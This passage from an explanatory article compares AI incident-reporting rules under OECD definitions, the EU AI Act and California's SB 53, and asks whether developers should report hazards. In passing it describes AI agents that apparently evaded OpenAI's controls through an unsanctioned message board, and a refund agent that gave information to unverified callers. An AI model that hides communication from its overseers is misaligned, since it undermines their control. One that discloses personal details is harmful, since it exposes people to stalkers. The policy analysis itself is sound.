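| Term | Must harm have happened? | Who must report? | In force |
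|---|---|---|---|
| AI hazard (OECD) | No | Nobody, unless a country adopts a duty | Definition only |
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | Nobody, unless a country adopts a duty | Definition only |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | Yes, except for some deception | Developers of the largest models | Since January 2026 |

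### What falls through?

Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would require anyone to report the refund agent's test results. The four runs with unverified callers fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, but they harmed nobody. Even if the agent later gave a real address to a stalker, the EU reporting duty would probably not apply, because answering questions about refunds isn't normally a high-risk use. SB 53 would apply to the airline only if it had trained a very large model of its own.

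The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because it affected a real company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53, or under New York and Illinois laws with the same definition. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require injury or catastrophic harm, so only the fourth, deception, could apply.

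The incident would fall into the deception category only if it met all of that category's conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. METR later discovered the unsanctioned message board, which strengthens the case that the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but using a forbidden channel isn't necessarily deceptive.

SB 53's exception for evaluations may not have protected OpenAI. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss.

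Some laws make reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has increased. A developer often can't tell until somebody has investigated. Reports are supposed to start that investigation, but under these laws the developer doesn't have to report until it already knows much of the answer.

Tests of unreleased models can also fall outside the EU duty to report serious incidents, because Article 73 concerns systems already on the market. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in internal tests would therefore not have triggered the duty, even if it had been in force and the model had counted as a high-risk system.

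Public databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that collects events from news reports and uses language models to label each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If most articles about an event fit a different label, the monitor changes the event's label to that one. A hazard that a developer finds in a private test won't appear unless a journalist reports it, and the label may depend on which details journalists include.

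### Should developers have to report hazards?

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that in August OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to expand its safeguards, including a requirement to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what a government could learn from an event. Even when nobody was harmed, they would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, and they would require reports of model theft and loss of control.

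Other safety-critical industries have faced similar choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies and identifies seven features of a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporters are anonymous and how far a risk must have materialised. A law can combine a high threshold for mandatory reports with a voluntary channel for near misses, but the companies with the most to hide can choose not to use the voluntary channel.

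Requiring developers to report every hazard would produce an unmanageable number of reports. A developer that found a hazard in 0.4 percent of a million test runs would have to file 4,000 reports. Developers might also be tempted to test less so that they have fewer hazards to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which could combine events and leave out names. They also suggest minimum testing requirements so that companies can't avoid reports by testing less.

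California already has part of such a system. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could include the number of hazardous runs, their severity and the total number of runs, so that officials could compare rates as well as accounts of individual incidents. The public would see less than officials. The state will publish reports on critical safety incidents from 2027, but CalMatters, a California news organisation, reports that they will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved.
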